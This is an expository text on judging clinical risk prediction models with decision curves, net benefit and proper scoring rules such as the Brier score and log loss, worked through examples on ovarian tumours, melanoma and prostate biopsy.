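Whether a test is worth using can depend on people's preferences. The 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues describes 100 men with high PSA, 25 of whom have an aggressive prostate cancer. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men, including 22 of those with cancer. Using it would avoid 25 needless biopsies but miss three cancers. At a threshold of 10%, net benefit is 0.164 with the marker and 0.167 with biopsies for all, so using the marker is slightly worse. At 20%, net benefit is 0.095 with the marker and 0.063 with biopsies for all. The two strategies break even at about 11%, where 25 needless biopsies are as bad as three missed cancers.

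Obtaining the prediction may itself do harm. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues ask how many tests a doctor would do at most to find one case if the test were perfect. A doctor who would order at most 30 scans per cancer subtracts 1/30, or 0.033, from the model's net benefit at every threshold. The curve also assumes that people follow their own threshold, but an anxious doctor may order a biopsy despite a low predicted risk. Only a study of the model in use can measure how much net benefit is lost this way.

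### Which thresholds to show

The range of thresholds should cover those that reasonable users might choose for the decision. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined urologist who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. Some of his colleagues would use 6% or 7%. He thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because the biopsy itself causes an infection in about 4% of men. Some older patients might refuse a biopsy until their risk reached 15%, but he can't imagine many refusing at 20%. The curve should therefore run from 5% to 20%.

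Many papers report net benefit over a much wider range of thresholds than decision-makers would plausibly use. *Development and validation of a nutritional risk prediction model*, a study of patients with ulcerative colitis, concludes that its model is useful at thresholds from about 0.06 to 0.90. A threshold of 0.06 implies that failing to help an at-risk patient is about 16 times as bad as helping one who didn't need it. A threshold of 0.90 implies that unnecessary help is nine times as bad as failing to help. Hardly anyone would weigh the harms of nutritional support that way, so most of the range adds nothing to the case for the model. The paper also describes the method as avoiding the need to consider false positives and false negatives explicitly, although every threshold on the horizontal axis implies a relative weight for the two errors.

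Plotting a wide range of thresholds does no harm if the researchers say in advance which part they will interpret. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 but limits its interpretation to 0.05 to 0.30, because the action is sending a sample to an expert or taking more tissue. A threshold of 0.05 means counting a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unneeded second look, and a threshold of 0.30 means counting it as 2.3 times as bad.

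### The ovarian tumour model

ADNEX estimates, before an operation, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced surgery, which suits a cancer, and conservative surgery. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated it on 894 women who had surgery, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The results at the commonly recommended threshold of 10% were as follows.

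| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of 10% or more (advanced surgery) | 414 | 164 |
| Predicted risk below 10% (conservative surgery) | 20 | 296 |

The net benefit of using the model is

414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443.

Performing advanced surgery on everyone gives

434/894 − (460/894) × 1/9 = 0.485 − 0.057 = 0.428,

and performing it on no one gives zero. With a base rate of 49%, far above the threshold, operating extensively on everyone is the strategy to beat.

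The gap of 0.0144 is measured in malignant tumours treated per woman. Treating one such tumour counts as much as avoiding nine unnecessary operations, so the gap is equivalent to 0.13 fewer unnecessary operations per woman, or 13 per 100 women. The counts give the same result. Using the model spares 296 women an unnecessary operation but misses 20 cancers, which count as 180 operations, leaving 296 − 180 = 116, or 13 per 100 women. Because this is a net figure, it would be wrong to tell a hospital that 13 women in 100 will avoid surgery and no cancer will go undertreated. The model spares 33 in 100 an unnecessary operation and misses a cancer in about two in 100. Rousson and Zumbrunn formally separate net benefit for the treated from net benefit for the untreated, and 0.13 is the second kind, which suits decisions where the default is to treat.

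The difference in net benefit also shows how much data collection the model justifies. Using the model means assessing 1/0.0144, or about 70, women for the equivalent of one extra cancer treated. If a doctor considers that too many, the burden of collecting the model's inputs outweighs its benefit.

Van Calster and colleagues got their range of thresholds from clinicians in several countries. The answers ran from 5%, at which a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation, to 40%, at which it counts as 1.5 times as bad. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both default strategies throughout that range.

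Some researchers divide net benefit by the base rate, which makes the best possible value 1 in any population. This *standardised net benefit* is 0.912 for ADNEX. Van Calster and colleagues note that data scientists and clinicians may find it convenient for comparing studies with different base rates, while decision scientists object that the base rate is part of what makes a model useful. The objection is a strong one, because operating on everyone already has a standardised net benefit of 0.88, so ADNEX's high value is mostly due to how common cancer was among these women. The melanoma model has a standardised net benefit of only 0.42, yet its gain over the best default is equivalent to finding 21 more cancers per 1,000 patients, compared with 14 for ADNEX. Standardising never changes which strategy has the highest net benefit within one population. It is most useful for averaging over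 many data sets with very different base rates.

### What recalibration did

ADNEX underestimated risk in these women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues corrected this with *logistic recalibration*, which shifts and stretches all the predictions on the log-odds scale but leaves their order unchanged. They then recalculated every measure.

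| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −370 | −337 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy at 10% | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| Balanced accuracy at 10% | 0.799 | 0.700 |
| F1 at 10% | 0.818 | 0.756 |

Recalibration improved the probabilities, but accuracy fell by ten points. The reason can be worked out from the reported sensitivity and specificity. Recalibration raised the predicted risks, so 118 more women passed the 10% threshold, of whom 13 had a malignant tumour and 105 did not. Their risk was therefore 11%, just above the threshold, so operating on them is barely worthwhile for someone who accepts nine unnecessary operations per cancer. At that rate, finding 13 cancers justifies 117 unnecessary operations. That is 12 more than the 105 needed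 to find them, so net benefit rises by only 0.001.

A risk of 11% is far below the thresholds implied by accuracy (50%), balanced accuracy (the base rate, 49%) and F1 (half its current value, about 41%), so all three scores fell. The Brier score and log-likelihood improved because they measure how accurate the probabilities are at all levels of risk.

Van Calster and colleagues fitted the correction to the same 894 women they tested it on, which makes the recalibrated model look better than it would on new patients. The effect should be small because they fitted only two numbers. The near-identical net benefits are for a single threshold, so they don't show that ADNEX's miscalibration was harmless in general.

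### When a model is worse than no model

A decision curve sometimes falls below one of the two default lines. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives an exact condition for each case. Let s be the share of patients who get an alarm. Of all patients, s × (event rate among them) are correct alarms and s × (1 − event rate) are false ones. Putting these into the formula and simplifying gives

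net benefit = s × (event rate among patients with an alarm − c) / (1 − c).

This is above zero exactly when the event rate among the patients with an alarm is higher than the threshold. By a similar calculation,

net benefit − net benefit of acting on everyone = (1 − s) × (c − event rate among patients without an alarm) / (1 − c).

The model therefore beats acting on everyone exactly when the patients it does not flag have an event rate below the threshold. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX beats both acting on everyone and acting on no one. Of the women it flagged, 72% had a malignant tumour, compared with 6.3% of those it did not flag. If 32 of the 316 unflagged women had had cancer instead of 20, operating on everyone would have had a higher net benefit than using the model.

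A model that overestimates risk can have a lower net benefit than acting on no one. Suppose the melanoma model gave three times the true risk, up to a maximum of 100%, and the doctor's threshold was 15%. The model would put the 5% group at 15%, so the doctor would refer 400 patients, only 11% of whom had a melanoma. Net benefit would be −0.019, compared with 0 for referring no one, even though the model's AUC would still be 0.84. With the correct probabilities, net benefit at the same threshold would be 0.016.

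Underestimated risks lead to the opposite problem. Patients whose true risk is above the threshold are predicted to be below it, which can raise the event rate in the predicted low-risk group so much that acting on everyone is better. Hoessly uses these two problems to explain why earlier simulations found harm from overestimation mostly at thresholds above the base rate and harm from underestimation mostly below it. As an example from practice, Vickers and colleagues (2016) cite a British comparison of two models for heart disease and stroke, in which the well-established Framingham model had zero or negative net benefit at one widely used threshold. By Hoessly's condition, the rate of these diseases among the people it flagged as high-risk was at or below that threshold.

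If a model's probabilities match the observed frequencies at every level, its expected net benefit in the population as a whole is never below the treat-all or treat-none line, but the model can still do harm in parts of the population. Hoessly's example has 50 men and 50 women, a threshold of 50%, and a model that predicts either 80% or 20%.

| Group | Predicted risk | People | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
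| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% |
| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% |

The model predicts 80% for 50 people, of whom 40 are expected to have the event, and 20% for another 50, of whom 10 are, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. But the men it selects for treatment have a risk of 40%, so men as a group would be better off if none of them were treated. The women it rules out have a risk of 60%, so women would be better off if all of them were treated. Conversely, a model that predicts 80% and 20% when the true risks are 90% and 10% is miscalibrated, but its net benefit never falls below the treat-all or treat-none line.

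A decision curve from a limited sample can also dip below a line by chance. Hoessly suggests pairing the decision curve with a plot of the event rate among patients with an alarm. At high thresholds net benefit is usually so close to zero that the lines are hard to tell apart, but the event rate remains easy to read.

### Expected cost at the best cutoff

Net benefit fixes the cutoff at c. Another common approach uses c only to set the relative costs of errors, tries every possible cutoff on the test data, and reports the lowest expected cost. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues assigned a cost of 9 to a missed cancer and 1 to an unnecessary operation. The lowest expected cost was 0.355 per woman both before and after recalibration, at a cutoff of 6% for the original probabilities and 15% for the recalibrated ones.

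The two results had to be equal because recalibration kept the women in the same order, so the same splits were possible with both models. At the recommended 10% cutoff, the cost would have been higher than 0.355. From the counts above, it was (20 × 9 + 164)/894 = 0.385 with the original model and 0.371 with the recalibrated one. The corresponding net benefits are 0.443 and 0.444, compared with 0.446 at the best cutoff. Part of that remaining gap is luck, because the best cutoff was chosen with hindsight on these women.

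The difference is small for ADNEX but can be large. Millard and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with a base rate of 20%, drawing the scores from a bell curve centred on 0.6 for cases with the event and on 0.4 for the rest. Most cases without the event therefore got a score well above their true risk. At a threshold of 30%, those distributions imply that a user who treated the scores as true risks would raise an alarm for 80% of the cases without the event and get a net benefit of about −0.07. A user who knew to set the cutoff at a score of 0.54 would get about +0.10 from the same model, and the lowest-cost figure reflects only this second user.

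Millard and colleagues suggest adding a second curve to the plot, showing the highest net benefit that any cutoff could reach at each threshold. The gap between the two curves is the net benefit that recalibration alone could add. If the gap is large, the developer should fix the probabilities before looking for better predictors. A hospital that will choose its own cutoff from local data may reasonably care more about the upper curve, while the lower curve shows the net benefit for someone who receives only a percentage for a patient.

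### Do confidence intervals matter?

The 95% confidence interval for ADNEX's net benefit is 0.411 to 0.475, which includes 0.428, the net benefit of operating on everyone. Vickers and colleagues argue in a 2023 paper that such intervals should not affect the decision to use a model, although many readers would conclude from this one that ADNEX has no proven advantage.

They imagine a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. One bus has arrived in time on 70% of past trips and the other on 67%. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.6), but the statistician still has to take one of the buses, and it would be silly not to choose the first. A doctor treating a patient also has to choose, unlike a researcher testing a hypothesis, who can withhold judgement. If the calculation already includes all the relevant harms and benefits, the option with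 the higher expected value is the better choice even when the margin is small.

Their second argument is that doctors would go on doing unnecessary biopsies while waiting for a statistically significant result. They simulated a good model for prostate biopsies, with an AUC of 0.76 and almost perfect calibration, and tested it on 600 men. At a threshold of 10%, it saved the equivalent of nine biopsies per 100 men, but the confidence interval for its advantage over biopsying everyone just included zero. At that threshold, the study would have needed four or five times as many men for a good chance of a significant result. It would have needed about 12,000 men at a threshold of 7.5%, and even 250,000 would probably not have been enough at 5%.

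Kerr, Marsh and Janes argued in 2019 that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty, especially where the current policy is to treat no one. Hoessly also recommends confidence bands, since the observed net benefit varies from sample to sample. Vickers and colleagues reply to Kerr, Marsh and Janes that nobody has shown a real decision curve whose interpretation improved with a confidence interval. They accept that uncertainty can justify more research, and if the interval includes substantial harm, they would use the model now and collect more data. They prefer to estimate the value of the extra data, or the probability that the model is the best option. They also want good statistical evidence for the model before anyone draws a curve, because a model built from pure noise can look useful by chance.

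The two sides mostly agree that uncertainty matters for research, but they disagree over whether it should delay use. The bus example favours immediate use partly because neither bus is the status quo and a rider can switch tomorrow for free. A hospital that adopts a model pays for software and training, and may find it hard to stop. Once the comparison includes these costs and the difficulty of stopping, the option with the higher expected value is again the better choice, unless the hospital is unwilling to take risks. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) takes no position on whether users are indifferent to risk. It gives a method for estimating the uncertainty in net benefit, and suggests that more data may be desirable before a change of practice if the new strategy is too uncertain or very likely to be worse.

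Anyone who wants an interval should calculate it for the difference between two strategies. Vickers and colleagues point out that a sample with fewer cancers than usual lowers both the model's curve and the treat-everyone curve, so comparing one curve's interval with the other's central value is misleading. For ADNEX, a simple calculation from the four counts gives an interval of about 0.004 to 0.025 for the advantage over operating on everyone, or 3 to 23 fewer unnecessary operations per 100 women.

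### Training a model on net benefit

If users want the highest net benefit, a developer could train the model to maximise it directly. Most training maximises the likelihood of the data, or equivalently minimises log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities across the whole probability range. Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis*, proposed that this might not give the highest net benefit in at least some cases. Two studies from 2026 tried training models to maximise net benefit directly.

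A tiny change to a model's parameters usually moves no patient across the threshold, so net benefit stays the same and gives the training algorithm no indication of how to adjust the parameters. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, which counts a patient just below the threshold as partly treated. They started training from an ordinary model and made the curve steeper in stages.

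Simple models could reasonably be expected to gain from training for net benefit. Logistic regression fits a single straight line to the log-odds of the event. If the true relationship is curved, the line can't fit well everywhere, and it may fit badly around the threshold in order to fit well elsewhere. Training for net benefit could improve the fit near the threshold, where it affects decisions.

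They tested this on 44 public data sets, mostly at thresholds near the base rate or one minus the base rate (20% or 80% if the base rate was 20%). The table gives the average standardised net benefit over the 59 combinations of data set and threshold that left room for a difference.

| Type of model | Ordinary training | Training on smoothed net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.5669 | 0.5765 |
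| Generalized additive model (fits curves instead of lines) | 0.5921 | 0.5625 |
| XGBoost (combines many decision trees) | 0.6745 | 0.6723 to 0.6735 |

Logistic regression gained about 0.01 from the new training method, with a confidence interval that just included zero, and the gain vanished when the training sets were small. The more flexible models gained nothing. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost with ordinary training gained about 0.11. Logistic regression tended to gain most from the new method on the data sets where XGBoost beat it by the widest margin, as one would expect if the method only makes up for a model that is too simple. On data from the Framingham heart study, with 3,781 people and medically plausible thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%, the new method did slightly worse than ordinary training for all three types of model. Gorgels and colleagues conclude that the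 new method should not replace likelihood training in general. Their benchmark had no dedicated set of large medical data sets, and its thresholds came from base rates rather than from anyone's view of the costs.

For users who want a simple model, *Learning an interpretable risk scoring system for maximizing decision net benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) describes how to build scorecards with small whole numbers that a person can add up by hand. Training searches for the points and cutoffs that maximise a weighted sum of net benefit over several thresholds. The example predicts serious late payment from the records of 150,000 borrowers. An earlier late payment adds 9 points, using the full credit limit adds 10, and having at least eight open loans or credit lines adds 1, while being 52 or older or having a property loan subtracts points. Predicted risk is 2.8% for borrowers with up to 9 points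 and 14% for those with 10 to 14, so a lender with a 10% threshold would look more closely at anyone with 10 points or more.

Chi and Birbil also prove that, for a fixed set of thresholds, a high area under the net benefit curve guarantees a certain level of discrimination, but good discrimination doesn't guarantee high net benefit. Net benefit depends only on which side of each threshold a prediction falls, so they calibrate the probabilities in a separate step after training and show that this need not lower this area on the training data. In tests on eight public data sets and a large set of credit records, their scorecards did as well as or better than other simple methods, including logistic regression and decision trees. That fits the result of Gorgels and colleagues, because a scorecard with five whole numbers is a very inflexible model.

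## Scores that average over a range of costs

A decision curve leaves the choice of threshold to the reader, but a developer who must pick one model for many users may want a single number. Chi and Birbil added up net benefit over a few thresholds to get one. Similarly, the Brier score and log loss, which many developers already calculate, each add up a model's expected cost over every cost ratio c between 0 and 1. They differ only in how much weight they give each ratio.

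### The Brier score as an average cost

Take one patient with a predicted probability x, and imagine a crowd of doctors whose cost ratios run evenly from 0 to 1. Each doctor refers the patient if x is at least their own c. If the mole is harmless, every doctor with c below x raises a false alarm, which costs c. Averaged over the crowd, the cost is

∫₀ˣ c dc = x²/2.

If the mole is a melanoma, every doctor with c above x sends the patient home, which costs 1−c. The average is then

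∫ₓ¹ (1−c) dc = (1−x)²/2.

Both results are half the squared error of the prediction, so the Brier score is twice the expected cost averaged over all cost ratios with equal weight.

The melanoma clinic's model has a Brier score of 0.0375, so its average cost should be 18.8 per 1,000 patients. The table splits that cost across ranges of the cost ratio. Its last two columns give each range's share of the Brier score and of the log loss (0.146).

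| Cost ratio c | Patients referred | Contribution to average cost | Share of Brier score | Share of log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 1% to 5% | 400 | 0.66 | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| 5% to 20% | 100 | 4.09 | 21.8% | 28.3% |
| 20% to 65% | 20 | 10.91 | 58.1% | 33.8% |
| 65% to 100% | 0 | 3.06 | 16.3% | 14.7% |

About a third of this model's Brier score comes from cost ratios above 50%, where a needless biopsy counts as worse than a missed melanoma.

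Sources differ in how they treat the factor of two. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, assign a cost of 2c to a false alarm and 2(1−c) to a miss, so the average cost equals the Brier score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) uses the same convention. Flores and colleagues use c and 1−c, as here, but state that the average equals the Brier score, although the proof in their appendix shows that the score is twice the average. The error doesn't change which model scores better, but it doubles any cost that a reader takes from the score.

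### Why every proper score has this form

Shuford, Albert and Massengill published the underlying result in 1966, in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*. They wanted a way to mark tests on which students state probabilities, so that students maximise their expected mark only by reporting their honest beliefs. Leonard Savage gave another form of the result in 1971. Mark Schervish extended it in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) and, according to Flores and colleagues, recognised that the sum is over decision problems with different cost ratios.

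For a smooth score the argument is short. Let S₀(x) be the loss from predicting x when the event is absent and S₁(x) the loss when it is present. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is (1−p)S₀(x) + pS₁(x). For a proper score this is lowest at x = p, so its slope there must be zero:

(1−p) S₀′(p) + p S₁′(p) = 0.

Since this holds for every p, the two slopes are tied together:

S₀′(p) / p = −S₁′(p) / (1−p).

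Call this common value w(p). If a perfect prediction has no loss, adding up the slopes gives

S₀(x) = ∫₀ˣ c w(c) dc and S₁(x) = ∫ₓ¹ (1−c) w(c) dc.

The factors c and 1−c are the costs of a false alarm and a miss, so the score is the user's cost summed over all cost ratios with weight w(c). The weight can't be negative, because raising the prediction x changes the expected loss at a rate of w(x)(x−p), where p is the true probability. With a negative weight, moving the prediction away from p would lower the expected loss.

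Squared error has S₀(x) = x², with slope 2x, so w is 2 everywhere. Log loss has S₀(x) = −ln(1−x), with slope 1/(1−x), so w(c) = 1/(c(1−c)). Accuracy has jumps instead of slopes, but Schervish's version covers it, with all the weight at c = 1/2. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) calls the result essentially a consequence of Taylor's theorem and loosely compares it to the Fourier transform, which builds a complicated signal out of simple waves.

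A model with a lower expected cost at every c therefore has a better value on every proper score. When neither model is better at every c, two proper scores can rank them differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare forecasts of whether a solar flare above a certain strength will occur the next day. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast has a better Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193). But its log loss is infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin's, because log loss is infinite when an event given a 0% chance happens.

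Log loss is so severe because its weight rises from 4 at c = 0.5 to 101 at c = 0.01. It gives users for whom a miss is 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm the same weight as users for whom it is 1 to 10 times as bad. The Brier score gives the 1-to-10 group about five times as much weight as the 10-to-100 group. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that log loss makes it an "unforgivable sin" to call a very improbable event impossible, a value judgment he thought unacceptable. A harsh penalty seems more reasonable when a melanoma model tells a patient that there is no risk at all.

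### Multiplying errors by their costs

Neither the Brier score nor log loss reflects the clinic's own view that a missed melanoma is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. The obvious fix is to multiply the squared error by nine whenever the patient has a melanoma. With a general multiplier m, the expected loss from predicting x is

m p (1−x)² + (1−p) x².

Setting the slope to zero gives the best prediction:

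x = mp / (mp + 1 − p).

The best prediction equals the true risk p only when m is 1, or when p is 0 or 1. With m = 9 and a true risk of 10%, the best prediction is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9) = 50%. Multiplying log loss by m causes the same distortion. The multiplier changes S₁ but not S₀, so their slopes no longer have the relationship that makes p the best prediction.

If the clinic judged models this way, it would prefer one with distorted probabilities. The original model has a weighted squared error of 0.288. Changing its four probabilities from 1%, 5%, 20% and 65% to 8%, 32%, 69% and 94% would lower the error by a third, to 0.192. But a doctor who applied the usual 10% threshold to the distorted probabilities would also refer the group originally at 5%, and the total cost would rise from 26 to 41. This happens because the harm of a miss is counted twice, once in the probabilities and again in the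 threshold.

A doctor who used a 50% cutoff could still make the right decisions with the distorted model, since its output reaches 50% when the true risk reaches 10%. But a patient told "32%" would be badly misinformed, and a doctor with different costs would need to undo the distortion first. To keep the probabilities calibrated, the costs have to change the weight on cost ratios, which alters both S₀ and S₁ in the right proportion.

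### The argument over the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, tested whether doctors could use the Brier score to choose between diagnostic tests. In one example, 20% of patients having cancer surgery have cancer in nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is relatively benign, while missing the cancer leads to a recurrence, so a low probability of cancer should be enough to justify removing them. One available test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%.

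The table gives their results. The final column shows the average cost per patient over ratios from 5% to 20%, calculated from the same sensitivities and specificities.

| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Average cost, c from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.059 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.100 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0 | 0.175 |

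The Brier score ranks both the specific test and treating no one above the sensitive test. These scores count a positive result as a prediction of 100% and a negative one as 0%. Using the observed risk after each result instead narrows the gap between the tests, but the specific test still scores better, at 0.117 against 0.139.

The expected cost per patient is 0.4c + 0.01(1−c) for the sensitive test and 0.04c + 0.1(1−c) for the specific test. The two are equal at c = 0.2, where a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The specific test has the lower expected cost at every higher value of c, which is four fifths of the range that the Brier score averages over. It therefore gets the better Brier score, although no surgeon in the example would have a c above 0.2.

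Assel and colleagues traced the problem to the score's dependence on how common the disease is. Flores and colleagues instead read the critique as an objection to averaging over implausible thresholds, a reading that explains the results well.

Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, discusses the related problem that the score ignores the direction of an error. For a patient with a true risk of 10%, a prediction of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, and a prediction of 25% has a worse score of 0.1125. The prediction of 0% misleads doctors whose cost ratio is below 10%, meaning those who think a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. The prediction of 25% misleads doctors whose cost ratio is between 10% and 25%, so it does no harm to the first group despite its worse score.

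### Limiting the range

Flores and colleagues replied to Assel with a score that averages the cost only over plausible ratios, from a to b. Its formula follows from the earlier integrals with new limits. If the prediction x lies outside the range, replace it with the nearer end, and call the result z. The average cost for one case is then

- (z² − a²) / (2(b − a)) if the event is absent,
- ((1 − z)² − (1 − b)²) / (2(b − a)) if the event is present.

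Suppose the range is 5% to 20% and a model gives a patient a 12% risk. Doctors with ratios from 5% to 12% refer the patient, so if the mole is harmless, the average cost over the whole range is (0.0144 − 0.0025)/0.3 = 0.040. Doctors with ratios from 12% to 20% send the patient home, so if the mole is a melanoma, the average cost is (0.7744 − 0.64)/0.3 = 0.448. The score treats a prediction of 65% as 20%, the top of the range, which costs 0.125 for a harmless mole and nothing for a melanoma.

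For a given outcome, all predictions above 20% get the same score, as do all predictions below 5%. This makes the score proper but not strictly proper. The lost detail doesn't matter to users whose thresholds for acting fall between 5% and 20%, because two predictions above that range, or two below it, lead them to the same action.

Limiting the range of costs can reverse a ranking of models. The rival model from the discussion of AUC also does worse on both full-range scores, but it has the lower average cost over the range that matters.

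| | Original model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Brier score | 0.0375 | 0.0394 |
| Log loss | 0.146 | 0.151 |
| Average cost per 1,000 patients, c from 5% to 20% | 27.3 | 24.3 |

Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data on breast cancer risk. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the guideline. A model that combines many decision trees, trained with an internal decision threshold of 2%, had a worse log loss than its ordinary version, at 0.193 against 0.155. But between 1.66% and 3%, its limited log loss was the lowest of the four models tested, at 0.0123 against 0.0153 for each of the others. The tuned model is a sensible choice for deciding on tamoxifen, but its poor full-range scores are a reason not to quote its percentages to patients or use it for another treatment.

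Flores and colleagues' reply is weaker as a replication. They reran Assel's simulations and report that the limited score ranks the strategies in almost the same order as net benefit at a 5% threshold. But their rerun differs from the original for most models that predict a probability. In the rerun, the model labelled as underestimating risk has a better Brier score than the one labelled well calibrated (0.15 against 0.17). That can't happen in a large sample if the two models rank patients identically and the second really is calibrated.

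Assel's original figures still support the reply. The Brier score is lower, and so better, for a model that underestimates risk (0.154) than for one that overestimates it (0.171), which Assel and colleagues consider the wrong ranking for this surgery. Net benefit is higher for the overestimating model at all three thresholds they report (5%, 10% and 20%), so its average over that range would almost certainly be higher too.

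The ends of the range still need to be chosen carefully. In the surgery example, treating everyone is better than using the specific test when the ratio is below about 12% and worse when it is above. Averaged over ratios from 5% to 20%, the specific test is slightly better. If the range stopped at 15%, treating everyone would be better, with an average cost of 0.080 against 0.094. The ranking here depends on the upper limit, which only someone who understands the operation can choose.

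Assel and colleagues made a narrower claim than their title might imply. They accept that the Brier score measures the overall quality of predictions, have used it in the early stages of building models, and didn't examine versions that include costs. For choosing a test, they prefer net benefit, and they argue that having a value at each threshold instead of a single score complicates the choice only if the ranking of tests changes within the reasonable range of thresholds. If the ranking stays the same, averaging over that range adds little. If it changes, the choice depends on how the average weights users with different thresholds, and a doctor who knows the patient's own threshold would do better to compare the tests at that threshold.

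### Average cost or average net benefit

An average over thresholds can use net benefit instead of expected cost. This gives more weight to users with high thresholds, because net benefit divides the cost at threshold c by 1−c. The weight rises only from 1.05 to 1.25 between thresholds of 5% and 20%, so the choice rarely matters in that range, but the weight is 10 at a threshold of 90%.

Whether to average expected cost or net benefit depends on why the threshold differs between users. In Ångström's cost-loss model, the costs of a false alarm (C) and a miss (L−C) add up to the loss L. Averaging expected cost with the total fixed at 1 therefore assumes that everyone has the same L and only C varies. Flores and colleagues think this suits prostate cancer screening, where patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. Net benefit instead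 holds L−C fixed, which assumes that patients who mind the side effects more also gain more from treatment.

Millard and colleagues find that neither assumption holds in general. They consider a model of heart disease risk that doctors use to decide whether to recommend lifestyle changes and whether to add statins. Adding statins prevents more disease, so the total L is larger for the statin decision and a fixed total is wrong. They also compare two osteoporosis treatments, teriparatide and bisphosphonates. Teriparatide works better but costs more, so the net benefit assumption would hold only if the extra effect exactly balanced the extra expense. They recommend working out the costs for each decision and weighting the average accordingly.

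### Smooth weights and the H-measure

A range that ends at a cost ratio of 20% gives full weight to 20% and none to 21%. A smooth weight avoids this jump. The usual choice is a beta distribution, whose two parameters determine where the weight peaks between 0 and 1 and how narrow the peak is. Beta(1,1) weights every cost ratio equally and gives the Brier score.

Hand's H-measure uses such a weight. He proposed reporting it twice, once with a weight based on the researcher's beliefs about the costs and once with a standard weight, Beta(2,2), which peaks at equal costs. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* later recommended a standard weight that peaks where c equals the base rate, the same ratio that balanced accuracy implies. The paper says this weight reduces to Beta(2,2) when the two classes are equally common, but its formula gives the flatter Beta(1.5,1.5).

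Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, apply smooth weights to the Brier score. In the method Flores and colleagues describe, an expert names the most plausible cost ratio, which sets the peak of an asymmetric distribution such as Beta(2,8). That distribution peaks at 12.5%, where a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm. The table compares how these choices would distribute weight at the clinic.

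| Weighting | Weight on c from 5% to 20% | Weight on c above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, Beta(1,1) | 15% | 50% |
| H-measure, original standard, Beta(2,2) | 10% | 50% |
| H-measure, later standard, base rate 5% | 25% | 27% |
| Weighted Brier score, Beta(2,8) | 49% | 2% |
| Score limited to 5% to 20% | 100% | 0% |

The original H-measure standard puts even less weight on the clinic's plausible range than the Brier score does. The later standard is better but still gives over a quarter of its weight to cost ratios at which a needless biopsy is worse than a missed melanoma. A weight chosen for the decision at hand does much better than either standard.

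The H-measure also differs from the other scores in assuming that the user finds the best cutoff for each cost ratio, so it measures only discrimination. The weighted Brier score assumes that the user acts when the predicted probability reaches c, so miscalibration raises it. Dividing a calibrated model's probabilities by three would leave its H-measure unchanged but worsen its weighted Brier score. Zhu and colleagues show that the weighted Brier score splits into calibration and discrimination parts, and they use the split to link it to the H-measure.

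Flores and colleagues object that experts can't easily say how widely a beta distribution should spread, and that its peak moves if one measures costs in log-odds instead of ratios. Experts can more easily give the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, which a decision curve already requires. However, the resulting score is sensitive to these limits, as the surgery example showed, so it makes sense to recalculate it with slightly different ones.

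### Plotting the whole range

Plotting expected cost against c avoids having to choose weights. Flores and colleagues trace such plots to 1955 work by Thompson and Brier, and several fields have since reinvented them under different names. A *Murphy diagram* and a *Brier curve* are the same plot. It assumes that the user acts when the predicted probability reaches c, and it doubles the costs, so the area under the curve is the Brier score and the height at c = 1/2 is the error rate. A *cost curve* instead uses the best possible cutoff at each cost ratio. In the original version, the horizontal axis combines the costs with the base rate.

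These are some points for the clinic's two models, without the doubling, as total cost per 1,000 patients:

| Cost ratio c | Original model | Rival | Refer everyone | Refer no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13 | 19 | 19 | 49 |
| 10% | 26 | 23 | 95 | 45 |
| 20% | 31 | 28 | 190 | 40 |
| 30% | 28 | 33 | 285 | 35 |
| 50% | 22 | 25 | 475 | 25 |

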